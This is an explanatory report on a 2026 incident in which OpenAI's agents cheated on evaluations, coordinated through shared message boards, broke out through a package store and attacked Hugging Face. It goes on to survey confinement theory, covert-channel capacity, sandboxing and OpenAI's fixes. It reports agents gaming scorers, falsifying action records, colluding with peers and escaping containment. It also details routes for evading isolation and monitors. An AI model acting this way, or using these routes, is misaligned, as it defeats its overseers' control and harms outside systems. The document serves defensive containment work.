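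A retrospective review can establish that a behaviour occurred, when it occurred and whether it earned a reward, but not what the model would have done without the collaboration tool. The number of serious cases might have risen because a more capable model finds more worth sharing, or because the tasks changed during training. OpenAI also improved its searches with the July behaviour in mind, so the review is better at finding similar behaviour than behaviour nobody has anticipated.

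Training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the collaboration tool and one without, would give stronger evidence but is expensive. A cheaper test would give saved versions of the model from different stages of training the same tasks and identical shared stores, then count how often instances of each version wrote to one another. This would show whether training changed the habit, but not which part of training was responsible.

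OpenAI plans to score runs for misaligned behaviour as well as success, filter synthetic training data that might pass on bad habits, and train agents to resist manipulation through channels they cannot verify. It will also set severity thresholds for intervening during a training run. The severe cases in its review are a good reason to have them.

If the new misconduct scores penalize what agents write in their reasoning, the models may learn to stop writing about cheating there, and investigators would lose their best source of evidence. The agents in July were remarkably open about cheating in their reasoning, even while they tried to falsify the record of their actions. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning itself.

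### The influence of other agents

More than 90% of the 533 established board members joined the attack on Hugging Face, the figure that looks most like evidence of peer pressure. METR found that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, and one gave its reasons for going ahead as "task impossible, peers doing it."

But these 533 had already chosen to take part in a board largely devoted to cheating, so their behavior is weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would respond. The roughly 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of the tens of thousands of agents in the whole evaluation. Most of the attackers were also instances of one model, with similar tasks and the same news in front of them, so they might have made the same choice without influencing one another.

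METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
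| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, the board influenced agents mainly because they learned about an opportunity there, and less through orders or loyalty. Training agents to refuse orders from strangers would then leave much of the problem unsolved, because an agent can act on a useful discovery without being asked.

Agents on the board also occasionally restrained one another. One found it could send email from a machine the group had taken over, and asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first complied. Another agent recognised malicious activity on Hugging Face and decided to avoid it. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did.

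The practical response is to train and instruct agents to treat unexpected messages as unverified information that does not authorize any action. Agents need the same precaution on permitted channels, where messages can also be malicious. This precaution would not have stopped an agent that wanted to attack Hugging Face for its own purposes, so it complements the work on tasks and rewards.

### Instructions and the harness

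OpenAI has tested one remedy that requires no retraining: giving a model the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before its task) from OpenAI's products. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The product harness and system prompt could reduce that tendency more than 100-fold compared with the kind of short, generic prompt that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

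The July agents' task also told them to use only the intended flaw and warned that other methods would fail. However, that rule was about what would score, and it encouraged them to study the scorer. The system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, encourages a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. Such a prompt can stay in place during a cybersecurity test, but the usual filters cannot. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of cases.

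The result is promising but preliminary. OpenAI's description omits the number of runs and the absolute rates. The result also concerns attacks on infrastructure, so it does not show whether agents would stop leaving one another notes. The company changed the prompt and the harness together, so it is impossible to tell which change helped. A harness might limit what an agent can do, while a prompt has to influence what it chooses to do.

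Even a 100-fold reduction may be too small for a laboratory that runs many agents. If 3% of the example laboratory's 1,000 runs would otherwise attack some outside system, the reduction lowers the expected number of attacks from 30 to 0.3. That still leaves a 26% chance of at least one attack, and one success may be enough for all the agents if they can communicate. With 20,000 runs, the expected number after the reduction is six.

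### How general the behaviour is

OpenAI describes the July incident as an outlier caused by a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that concentrating only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives are the same, will search hard for remaining weaknesses. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she also calls for shared rules for all developers.

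Her warning goes further than METR's findings, which did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour arose in training. But OpenAI's evidence gives her considerable support. Agents had built boards during training in May, the serious cases had increased, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside the internal research model.

How rare the behaviour was also depends on which agents one counts. The roughly 1,200 agents on the main board were at most about 6% of those in the evaluation. But if OpenAI distributed the tasks evenly, at least 4,400 agents received one of the 198 unsolved tasks. If all the board's members came from that group, up to 27% of the group joined. The true share could be much lower, because OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents, but the combination of conditions was not unusual within this evaluation.

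Other developers' models vary in how they respond to a hopeless task. In the published ExploitGym runs, which covered models from four developers, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped. In a few cases, an agent that had judged its flaw unusable began searching the program for new ones. The runs did not measure communication between agents, but they suggest that the tendency to look for another route is not limited to OpenAI's models, and that a model can also learn to stop.

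On this evidence, the habits behind the July attack were not exceptional, though its scale may well have been. A controlled experiment could test that more directly. The example laboratory could divide its 1,000 runs into four groups of 250, one for each combination of a solvable or impossible task and a package store with or without a note from another agent. Each run would need its own copy of the store, or the runs would influence one another. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the note. The experiment could detect a large difference, such as 5% of agents writing messages in one group and 15% in another, but it could miss rare behaviour. If no agent in a group wrote a message, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, which is 240 agents in an evaluation of 20,000.

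## Finding every path by which data could pass

Better tasks and training can make agents less likely to look for one another, but across thousands of runs a few agents will probably still try. Whether they succeed depends on which routes are open for data to pass between them. Computer scientists have studied how to find such routes since the early 1970s, and their methods apply to AI systems with little change.

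### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it can pass information only to the program that called it. He imagined a customer who gives private data to a service, a program owned by somebody else, and wants to be sure that the service does not send the data to that owner. The customer can point to wrong answers if the service calculates badly, but usually has nothing to notice if it leaks data, because the answers are still right.

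In a laboratory, the run corresponds to Lampson's confined service, the harness to its caller, and every other run to the service's owner. Isolated runs cannot agree on a code in advance, as the service and its owner could, but runs of the same model may independently think of the same meeting place, much as two agents on the July board each came up with personal mailboxes.

Lampson divided the possible routes into storage, legitimate channels and covert channels. Storage is anything the system keeps that the confined program can write and another program can read, immediately or much later. OpenAI's package store was one example. A less obvious example is the lock that stops two programs from changing a file at the same time, since other programs can tell whether the file is locked.

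Legitimate channels are outputs that the program has to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for a service, which must go to the service's owner but could depend on the customer's data. A strict format for bills can cut the leak to a few bits, but eliminating it is much harder. The score of a training run is similar, because it affects the weights that later runs use. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, but the weight update also depends on what the agent did, so the update can pass on more. That is probably how the habit of building message boards continued after OpenAI's first store was gone.

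Covert channels use something that nobody meant to carry information, such as a program's effect on the speed of a shared machine.

The simplest way to confine a program is to forbid it to call any other program. Lampson considered this impractical, because even asking the operating system for a file is such a call. He proposed a weaker rule, under which a confined program may call any program the customer trusts not to leak, and any other program it calls must be confined too. By this rule, a laboratory must either have good reason to trust its package store to keep runs apart or give each run a separate store.

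The rule has to apply to the whole chain, since the store may call other systems. OpenAI learned this from the incident and now lists cloud infrastructure and private network links, as well as shared services, as possible ways out.

Lampson did not expect anyone to find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. His own list contained only the leaks he could think of.

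### A definition of isolation

Showing that a system has no leaks requires a definition of isolation, because a list of known leaks may be incomplete. The most influential definition is noninterference, from *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

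To put this in symbols, let w be a sequence of actions by everyone who uses the system. Let purge_A(w) be the same sequence with all of A's actions deleted, and let out_B(w) be what B observes at the end. A does not interfere with B if, for every possible w,

out_B(w) = out_B(purge_A(w)).

Suppose run A uploads a file to the package store, run C installs a library, and run B then lists the store's contents. B's list includes A's file. Deleting A's upload from the sequence would remove the file from B's list, so A interferes with B, even if B ignores the file or cannot make sense of it.

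Noninterference must hold for every possible w, so testing cannot prove it, but a single sequence in which B sees a difference refutes it. A laboratory can look for such differences by replacing B with a fixed script and running it with A active and with A absent. The script must be fixed because an agent's own random choices could also cause differences between runs. Any difference in what the script receives, including how long it waits, points to a path from A to B.

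The definition also covers only one direction, so isolating two runs from each other takes two statements, and isolating all 1,000 runs in the example laboratory takes 999,000. Instead of proving each statement separately, a designer would prove the property once for any two runs on the system.

Such a proof covers only the outputs that the designer included. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users may learn things in ways their model does not describe. If a model of the package store includes its lists but not its response times, a proof of noninterference does not rule out one run signalling to another by slowing the store down. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the specifications of a range of formally verified systems and found that they define noninterference differently, often in small ways that complicate what each proof guarantees. A supplier's claim of "verified isolation"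 is therefore hard to assess without the exact definition and a list of the outputs the proof covers.

Laboratories also want some runs to influence other systems, but only through a particular intermediary. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) discusses an encryption device with this requirement. The private side may influence the public network only through the encryption unit, or through a bypass for the addresses that the network needs to read.

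The original definition has no useful interpretation for such a policy. Rushby adopts a later version in which an action may affect the far side only if the intermediary has acted in between. In a laboratory, the intermediary could be the grader, which reads a run's answer and passes a score to the training program. A grader that copied one run's answer into another run's task would still satisfy the policy, because specifying what the intermediary must do is, as Rushby notes, a separate problem.

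### The shared resource matrix

Noninterference is a test for a suspected path, but the laboratory still has to find the paths worth testing. Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), offers a procedure for this. Adapted to a laboratory, it has five steps:

1. List everything that more than one run can change or observe, and divide each item into attributes. One run may be able to see only a file's size, and another only whether someone has locked it.
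2. List the operations that runs can perform. For each one, mark the attributes it changes and the attributes it observes.
3. Add the indirect observations, and repeat until no new marks appear.
4. Discard any attribute that runs can only change or only observe, and examine the rest one at a time.
5. Estimate how much data each remaining channel could carry, and decide whether to close it, slow it down or accept it.

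Kemmerer illustrates the third step with a login operation, which reads the password file and then updates a list of active users. Anyone who can see the list indirectly observes the password file, so the analyst has to check that the list reveals nothing about passwords. This step is mechanical, and Kemmerer had a program that did it.

The fourth step requires judgement. An attribute is harmless if it reveals nothing useful, or if the only run that can observe a change is the run that made it. It also adds nothing if the two runs already have a permitted channel. Otherwise it is a potential channel if the sender and receiver have some way to start the exchange and stay synchronised. For a timing channel, both also need a clock, and the sender must be able to affect how long something takes for the receiver. In Kemmerer's example, a small file system with eight operations, five attributes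 reached this step. Two of them, whether a file was locked and which processes had it open, turned out to be potential channels.

The table below applies the method to the example laboratory. For this table, the laboratory also has a status page, which a program generates from the log entries to help agents decide when to retry a failed request.

| Attribute | Runs that can change it | Runs that can observe it | Pairs linked directly |
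|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the package store | All | All | 499,500 |
| Record of packages already fetched | All, by installing software | All | 499,500 |
| A run's own results folder | That run | That run | 0 |
| Free space in the results store | All | All, when a write fails | 499,500 |
| Processor load on a host | The 20 on that host | The same 20 | 9,500 across 50 hosts |
| Log entries | All | None | 0 |
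| Status page | None | All | 0 |

The last two rows together form a path that an analyst would miss by checking each row separately. Runs can write log entries but not read them, and can read the status page but not change it. A program generates the status page from the log, so each run can indirectly observe what the others have logged. The amount of data that passes depends on what the page shows. If it shows only "busy" or "normal", it carries one bit at a time, but if it quotes recent error messages, it can carry whole sentences.

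The free space in the results store is also easy to miss because a written description may mention the private folders but omit the disk they share. Kemmerer warns that some channels appear only in the finished system, where memory and disk can run out. When the agents' traffic brought down OpenAI's package store, any run that tried to install software could have detected the outage.

The matrix must record what the system allows, which may be more than the rules allow. For example, a matrix based on the intended use of OpenAI's shared credential would not have shown that the credential allowed writing.

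Undiscovered flaws are a harder problem because no matrix can list them, and agents found several in OpenAI's store. When a specification does not determine the result of an operation, Kemmerer's rule is to assume that the operation could observe everything. A laboratory could treat outside software the same way and assume that any run able to contact a service might gain control of it. On that assumption, even a package store with no write permissions links all 499,500 pairs.

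Goguen and Meseguer criticise methods that follow every indirect flow for leaving analysts with many cases that cannot occur. They prefer to start from what must not happen and prove that it does not. But a proof needs a precise model of the system, which a laboratory with outside software and frequent changes rarely has. Analysts can start the matrix from an ordinary written description and add detail as the system develops. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both methods to the design of a real secure computer, compared their strengths and weaknesses, and drew up criteria for an ideal tool.

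Kemmerer's method increases confidence that the analyst has found every channel, but Kemmerer does not claim that it guarantees this. The method also assumes a single processor that runs one process at a time. A modern host runs many processes at once on hardware with more shared parts, so the matrix needs more rows and the analyst is more likely to miss one.

### Counting the connected pairs

The number of linked pairs gives a rough measure of how far a laboratory is from isolation. If N runs fall into groups of m, and every run in a group can reach every other, the number of linked pairs is

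N × (m − 1) / 2.

One writable package store links all 1,000 runs to each other, making 499,500 linked pairs. If it were the only service the runs had in common, removing it would leave the 9,500 pairs on shared hosts, a reduction of 98%. Giving each run its own host would remove the links through shared hosts, but would take 1,000 hosts instead of 50.

In the laboratory described in the table, however, removing the package store separates no pairs, because the results store and the status page still link every run to every other. The count of linked pairs may stay at 499,500 until the laboratory closes the last route that all the runs share, so the number of routes closed is a misleading measure of progress.

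Groups can also merge. Suppose shared hosts are the only remaining paths between runs, and the laboratory then gives two runs on different hosts a permitted channel for a joint task. If both runs relay messages, the 20 runs on one host can reach the 20 on the other, so a single approved connection adds 400 linked pairs.

The number of pairs of runs that could exchange data also grows over time, but only through storage. Two runs must overlap to signal through processor load, but a run can read a file after the run that wrote it has ended. If three successive batches of 1,000 runs use the same uncleared store, it connects 3,000 runs, or 4,498,500 pairs.

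### Paths that are easy to overlook

People often miss a path because they think of an operation as reading when it also writes. A common example is a cache, which keeps a copy of what one user has requested so that the next request is faster. If agents in other runs can see what the cache holds, or notice that a reply came unusually quickly, they learn something about the earlier request. Logs have a similar effect wherever agents can read them or something a program has produced from them.

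Public websites can also keep such records. A request to read a page contains text, and some sites store that text where later visitors can find it. OpenAI gives an invented example, typical of what it saw in training, in which agents ask one another for test answers by sending requests that a shared index page stores. A rule that lets agents read the internet but not write to it may therefore not stop them from exchanging data.

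Shared credentials can hide paths between runs. Kemmerer's method ignores channels between processes that have the same permissions and may already communicate. If 1,000 runs log in to the package store with one credential, the store treats them as one user. An analyst who lists accounts will find one user who can read its own files and conclude that nothing has leaked. The matrix has to list the runs separately, even if they share an account.

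Files may remain after the permissions used to create them are withdrawn. On 19 July, a second group of agents found keys and code in OpenAI's store. The keys and code were in a part of its cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in, so withdrawing the shared credential earlier that month had not protected them. Temporary folders, saved disks and old versions of files also need to be checked for leftover data.

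Runs that share no internal system can still exchange data through systems outside the company. During the attack on Hugging Face, one evaluation run read four files of results from a public dataset. Code on the compromised machines had put the files there, and the run never contacted those machines. The matrix therefore needs a row for the public internet. If 100 of the example laboratory's runs have web access, that row records a possible path between all 4,950 pairs of them, even if they are isolated from each other inside the laboratory.

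The matrix also needs a row for permissions, because agents may be able to change them. Goguen and Meseguer model this with a table of what each user may do and a set of commands that alter the table. They note that when users can pass permissions to one another, it can become hard to tell whether anyone can break the security rules. At OpenAI, agents that obtained administrator access could change the settings meant to contain them. A laboratory should therefore prepare the matrix at least twice, once for ordinary runs and once for a run that has obtained the most powerful credential within its reach.

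### How much a hidden path can carry

A laboratory that shares hardware cannot close every path, so it has to know which ones matter. Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels, which is easier than eliminating them. To do that, the laboratory must first estimate each channel's capacity.

Covert channels are usually noisy, because other programs also affect the speed of the machine. The simplest model of this is the binary symmetric channel. The sender transmits R bits a second, and each bit has the same probability p of arriving as its opposite, whether it is a 0 or a 1. The capacity, the highest rate at which data can get through reliably, is

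C = R × (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the fraction of the transmission that the sender must use to correct errors. It is 0 when every bit arrives intact and 1 when half the bits are wrong, because the receiver could then do as well by tossing a coin.

At 100 bits a second with 10% errors, H(p) is about 0.47 and the capacity is about 53 bits a second. Sending a 256-bit key, a common size for credentials that protect other data, takes about 5 seconds. Sending the example laboratory's weights, which are one terabyte or 8 trillion bits, takes about 4,800 years. Even a thousand such channels in parallel would need almost five years.

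These figures are estimates. Codes approach the capacity limit only for long messages, so a short key will take somewhat longer than 5 seconds. The model also does not include bits that may be lost or duplicated on a busy host.

More noise slows a channel but does not close it. With 40% errors, the same channel still carries 2.9 bits a second, enough to send the key in about a minute and a half. Lampson made the general point that suitable coding can get information through if a program has any effect on the system, however slight. Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics, describes a demonstration in which text typed into one process appeared in another a little later, with occasional wrong characters. It also describes how users could signal through many shared resources, so blocking one achieved little.

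Kemmerer's method revealed several channels in the design of a secure network device. The fastest could carry up to 5,000 bits a second and a typical one 20, although noise would reduce both rates in practice. The designers then changed the device to block or slow the channels.

The US Defense Department set thresholds for covert channels in the Orange Book, its criteria for secure computer systems, which became a department standard in 1985. The department classed a bandwidth above 100 bits a second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered channels with a maximum bandwidth below 1 bit a second acceptable in most settings. A later guide to covert channel analysis, part of the government's *Rainbow Books* series, lists the shared resource matrix as one method for finding them.

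The table gives the time needed at each of these rates. The note is 10,000 characters long, at 8 bits each.

| Rate | Bits per second | 256-bit key | Note | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, limit for "acceptable" | 1 | 4 minutes | 22 hours | 250,000 years |
| Typical channel found by Kemmerer | 20 | 13 seconds | 67 minutes | 13,000 years |
| Worked example, after errors | 53 | 5 seconds | 25 minutes | 4,800 years |
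| Orange Book, limit for "high" | 100 | 3 seconds | 13 minutes | 2,500 years |
| Fastest channel found by Kemmerer | 5,000 | 0.05 seconds | 16 seconds | 51 years |

The Orange Book's lower limit of 1 bit a second is too high for AI runs that last for days. At that rate, a two-day run could send about 21,600 characters, more than enough for a set of credentials and instructions for using them. The answer to a multiple-choice question with four options takes only two bits, and whether another run's submission passed takes only one. For a laboratory that wants independent test results, the total amount of data that could pass during a run, and what it might contain, matter more than the rate.

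The 731-megabyte benchmark file that agents copied in July would have taken about three and a half years to send over the channel in the worked example. Such slow channels pose little threat to model weights, but an ordinary network connection of one gigabit a second could carry the whole terabyte in just over two hours. The exchanges that OpenAI describes ran through files and stored records, which offer far more capacity than timing channels and can be read later. A laboratory with limited time should therefore examine shared storage first, then timing channels, starting with hosts where one run can read a key that the others cannot.

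## Separating systems that must not communicate

Most of the data that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July passed through a service outside their sandboxes, so stronger sandboxes alone would not have kept the agents apart. A laboratory also needs controls on the network, the credentials, the package store and whatever a run leaves behind. Each of these layers blocks only some paths, and even together they do not cover hardware shared between runs.

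### Three kinds of sandbox

A container is a set of ordinary processes to which the operating system shows only part of the machine. The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) explains that one mechanism gives each container its own view of processes, files and the network, while another limits the processor time and memory it can use. Two runs in separate containers cannot read each other's files, and neither can use up all the memory. But both send requests to the host's kernel, and an agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel may gain control of the host and every run on it.

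A user-space kernel is a program that handles many of these requests itself, so fewer of them reach the host's kernel. Google's gVisor is one example. In The Stack, a technology news site, Bhardwaj points out that an attacker might still take over gVisor and then use a second flaw to reach the host.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's hardware helps keep it separate from the host. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents, argues that an agent would have to break through the program that runs the virtual machine before reaching the host. Amazon's cloud services use one such program, Firecracker, as do several companies that rent out sandboxes for agents. Bhardwaj says OpenAI chose microVMs too.

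A 2026 comparison of five sandbox products examined how far these distinctions hold in practice. It combined six measures: how much of the host a sandboxed program can reach, how much information leaks, whether an operator can add further layers, the record of published flaws, how quickly flaws are fixed, and how thoroughly developers test the software with automatically generated inputs. The three types differed clearly on every measure of architecture, but products of the same type did not.

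The most important difference for an operator was how quickly each product adopted fixes. The developers of the underlying software usually had a fix ready on the day they announced a flaw. Some products adopted these fixes immediately, another took more than 471 days, and others never adopted them or took an unknown amount of time. The comparison does not rank the products overall. A clean record is weak evidence of security, because a product with no published flaws, public testing or academic study may never have been examined.

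Stronger types of isolation add more overhead, although the difference is often small for agents. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security system for AI in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. The model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so this adds at most 1%. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on a lighter sandbox, argues that containers and microVMs can be disproportionate for code that runs for only 50 milliseconds. A microVM that takes half a second to start would take ten times as long as the task itself, but that delay would hardly matter in a run that lasts two days.

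Graphics processors can make full isolation harder. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a design for supervising coding agents that uses a virtual machine for full isolation. If the agent needs a graphics processor that would be too troublesome to connect to a virtual machine, the design uses a container instead, which the paper describes as a weaker boundary.

### Network rules outside the sandbox

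An agent that gains full control of its sandbox can change any network rule enforced inside it. The laboratory therefore needs separate rules outside the sandbox, on the host or on network equipment. These should block all outbound traffic by default and allow only the connections that a run needs. They must also cover traffic between sandboxes, because two sandboxes on the same internal network could otherwise contact each other directly.

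A microVM can make this separation easier. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives every job its own virtual machine and uses a Firecracker feature that lets the host control which channels it offers.

A list of allowed destinations controls where a run can connect, but not what it does there. The list in *Steerability via constraints* includes GitHub and Hugging Face, which both accept uploads. Two runs with accounts on either site could leave files for each other without breaking any network rule. A finer rule could let a run download from certain addresses but not upload to them. *Sandlock* supports such rules, unlike the usual container and microVM tools. Even so, a download request can leave a trace that another run can read.

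A program that takes over a service it is allowed to contact can also connect to anything that service can reach. The software company GitLab makes this general point in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026).

### Why blocking the internet failed at OpenAI

The runs behind the July incident had no direct internet access. On 9 July, an agent with full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package store, which accepted requests from sandboxes and could reach the internet. The store therefore connected the sandboxes to the internet, although the network rules were supposed to keep them apart.

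Some security specialists, such as Rafe Pilling of Sophos, argue that such tests belong in an environment with no internet connection (IT Brew, *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*). That would probably have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have stopped the runs from communicating with each other, because the first message board, in May, was inside OpenAI's own network.

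A worked example shows how much one such service can matter. Suppose the example laboratory has a sandbox layer and an outside network rule, and each has a 10% chance of failing during an evaluation. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together 1% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that agents find a way around both through the package store. The chance that they get out is

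1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) = 5.95%.

The store has raised the risk from 1% to about 6%. The table compares several ways to reduce it.

| Change | Chance that agents get out |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| Halve the failure rate of both layers | 5.2% |
| Add a third layer with a 10% failure rate, which the store also bypasses | 5.1% |
| Halve the chance of a route through the store | 3.5% |
| Restrict the store's own connections with a rule that fails 10% of the time | 1.5% |

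Adding layers around the sandbox achieves little while the store's connections bypass them. Restricting those connections is far more effective, but runs can still exchange data with one another through the store.

The 1% figure also depends on the layers failing independently, which a laboratory should not take for granted. Two layers may run the same software or accept the same administrator's password. If the network rule fails half the times the sandbox does, both fail together 5% of the time, even before counting the store.

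### A separate credential for each run

If each run has its own credential, the package store can set separate permissions for each run, and its records can show which run uploaded a file. A short lifetime limits the damage when someone copies a credential. Suppose the example laboratory replaces every run's credential once an hour. A credential copied at a random moment then works for another half hour on average, and the laboratory must issue a new credential every 3.6 seconds across all runs, which is a light load for an automated system.

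One run can still pass its credential to another. The laboratory can make the copy useless by having the store accept each credential only from the sandbox it was issued to.

*Tracekit Box* keeps the real credential out of the sandbox, a virtual machine that holds only a placeholder. A proxy program on the host handles the sandbox's traffic. It inserts the real credential into requests to approved addresses and removes it from any replies, so the agent can use the credential without seeing it. The protection covers only traffic that the proxy can read, and the agent can still misuse whatever access the credential provides.

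Credentials also cannot separate runs if the service they give access to does not keep those runs apart. In early July, OpenAI withdrew its shared credential, blocked the vulnerable parts of the store and restricted the requests that agents could make. The agents could still build a new board, because the store kept traces of one run's requests where other runs could see them.

### Package stores and leftover data

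A read-only package store removes the simplest path, since runs can fetch software but cannot leave files. However, the store's own software enforces that rule, so an agent that takes over the store can ignore it. GitLab recommends four precautions:

- Block functions that a run never needs, such as those for administering the store.
- Let the store contact only the sources from which it copies software.
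- Watch for unusual traffic, such as large uploads or long connections.
- Secure every internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were on the public internet.

A separate store for each run also prevents one run from seeing another's requests. To save space, runs can share a read-only base and keep only their own additions in their private stores. Suppose the example laboratory's software collection takes up 50 gigabytes. A full copy for each of the 1,000 runs would need 50 terabytes. One read-only copy on each of the 50 hosts needs 2.5 terabytes, and if every run adds 0.2 gigabytes of its own, the private files take up another 0.2 terabytes.

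Keeping the software on a disk attached to the sandbox also means that the run does not need to contact a store over the network, so there is no store for an agent to take over. *Steerability via constraints* describes a similar arrangement for source code, in which the agent can read the original and work on a copy but cannot write changes back.

Private disks are also easy to clear, because the laboratory can delete a run's disk when the run ends without affecting other runs. *Sandlock* can hold back a run's changes to files until the end and then keep or discard them. A shared store is harder to clear because other runs are often still using it. A clean-up that misses part of a service can leave data behind, such as the keys that agents found in OpenAI's cache on 19 July.

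Deletion protects later runs from earlier ones, but it doesn't separate runs that overlap. It can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI took its compromised package store offline in early July, it preserved the storage, which investigators would need to reconstruct events. Before deleting anything, a laboratory should copy its records to a place that no run can reach.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes how the company first paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume.

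OpenAI's technical report, published later the same month, lists many measures under the heading "Changes made" but describes several of them as still in progress. The table separates the completed measures from the unfinished ones, using the company's later statements where available.

| Measure | Status, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| No shared package-store credential for new research runs | Done on 5 and 6 July |
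| Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code | Required by August |
| Separate network controls at the sandbox and around the cluster | In place for high-risk runs by August |
| Removal of potentially vulnerable shared services | Some gone by August; work on the others under way |
| Approved destinations only, across all research clusters | Under way in August |
| No live internet in training of the most advanced models | In place before 20 September, then strengthened |
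| Whole cluster cut off from the internet | In place by November |
| Continuous attacks by OpenAI's own agents to test the boundaries | In development in August, running by November |
| Return of broader internet access | Conditional on better safeguards, with no date |

The ban on live internet access failed at first. OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages on which models can practise browsing. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company says a model used a configuration error to get out of it on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and resumed on 1 October.

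According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, the company has since adopted a stricter standard, under which the limits on an agent's access must hold even against sustained and sophisticated attempts to get around them. In November, OpenAI described three layers around its research models in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026): sandboxes that limit privileges, virtual machines, and network controls that disconnect the whole cluster.

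OpenAI tested the strengthened environment by telling teams of its own agents to break out. It had kept a few connections to services for measurements, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in "almost every one" of these services and gained limited internet access through them. Services that a laboratory can hardly do without therefore had weaknesses similar to the one in the package store in July. OpenAI says it has addressed the flaws with patches and tighter network restrictions.

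Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found other flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all of these flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

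### Hardware that runs share

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its test agents, when told to try, had communicated between isolated environments through shared hardware. Nothing suggests that agents did this in July, when they had much easier ways to communicate. But even a slow hardware channel can transmit a credential in seconds, so a laboratory that has closed its shared services still has to decide how much hardware its runs may share.

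Giving each run its own host is the most thorough separation, but the example laboratory would need 20 times as many hosts. A compromise is to give only the most dangerous runs their own hosts. If 50 of the 1,000 runs are in that group, they need 50 hosts, and the remaining 950 fit on 48. The total of 98 is still almost double the original 50.

Choosing carefully which runs share a host costs much less. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks. If all the attempts at a task are on the same host, every one of the 9,500 pairs that share a host could usefully exchange answers. If the laboratory instead places 20 different tasks on each host, none of those pairs has a task in common. This makes the channels less useful but doesn't close them, because runs could still pass on credentials or relay answers through other runs.

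Another option is to let runs share a host but not a processor core, the part of a processor that executes a program's instructions. This closes channels inside the core, but cores usually still share the larger cache and the connection to memory. It wastes the most processor capacity when runs spend most of their time waiting. If every sandbox needed its own core, a machine with 128 cores could hold only 128 sandboxes, compared with the 3,200 light sandboxes that DeepSeek can fit on one machine.

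A laboratory can also partition the cache, the small, fast memory in which a processor keeps recently used data. Each run then gets its own, smaller portion, which slows programs that need a lot of cache. Processors also support only a limited number of partitions. If the example laboratory's hosts support 16 partitions each, it can separate only 16 runs per host instead of 20, and needs 63 hosts instead of 50. Partitioning the cache doesn't protect other shared parts, such as the connection to memory.

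Coarser clocks make it harder for a run to detect small differences in speed. The sandbox might report the time in steps of a millisecond instead of a fraction of a microsecond. Coarser clocks slow timing channels but may not close them, because a program can repeat a measurement many times and average the results. They also interfere with legitimate work, since an agent speeding up a program needs to measure its speed precisely.

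A run that holds only a placeholder for a credential cannot send the real one through any hardware channel, so these measures do not have to protect it. Keeping credentials on the host, as *Tracekit Box* does, is a sensible precaution even for a laboratory that cannot afford more hardware. It does not work for answers and hints, because the agent produces them during the run.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI also added monitoring for models' attempts to collaborate, so it does not rely entirely on closing every channel between them.

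### The cost to research

Strict isolation has already slowed OpenAI's work. The company said in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to research on its most advanced models, and that a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for safer environments. The pause in September lasted another 11 days.

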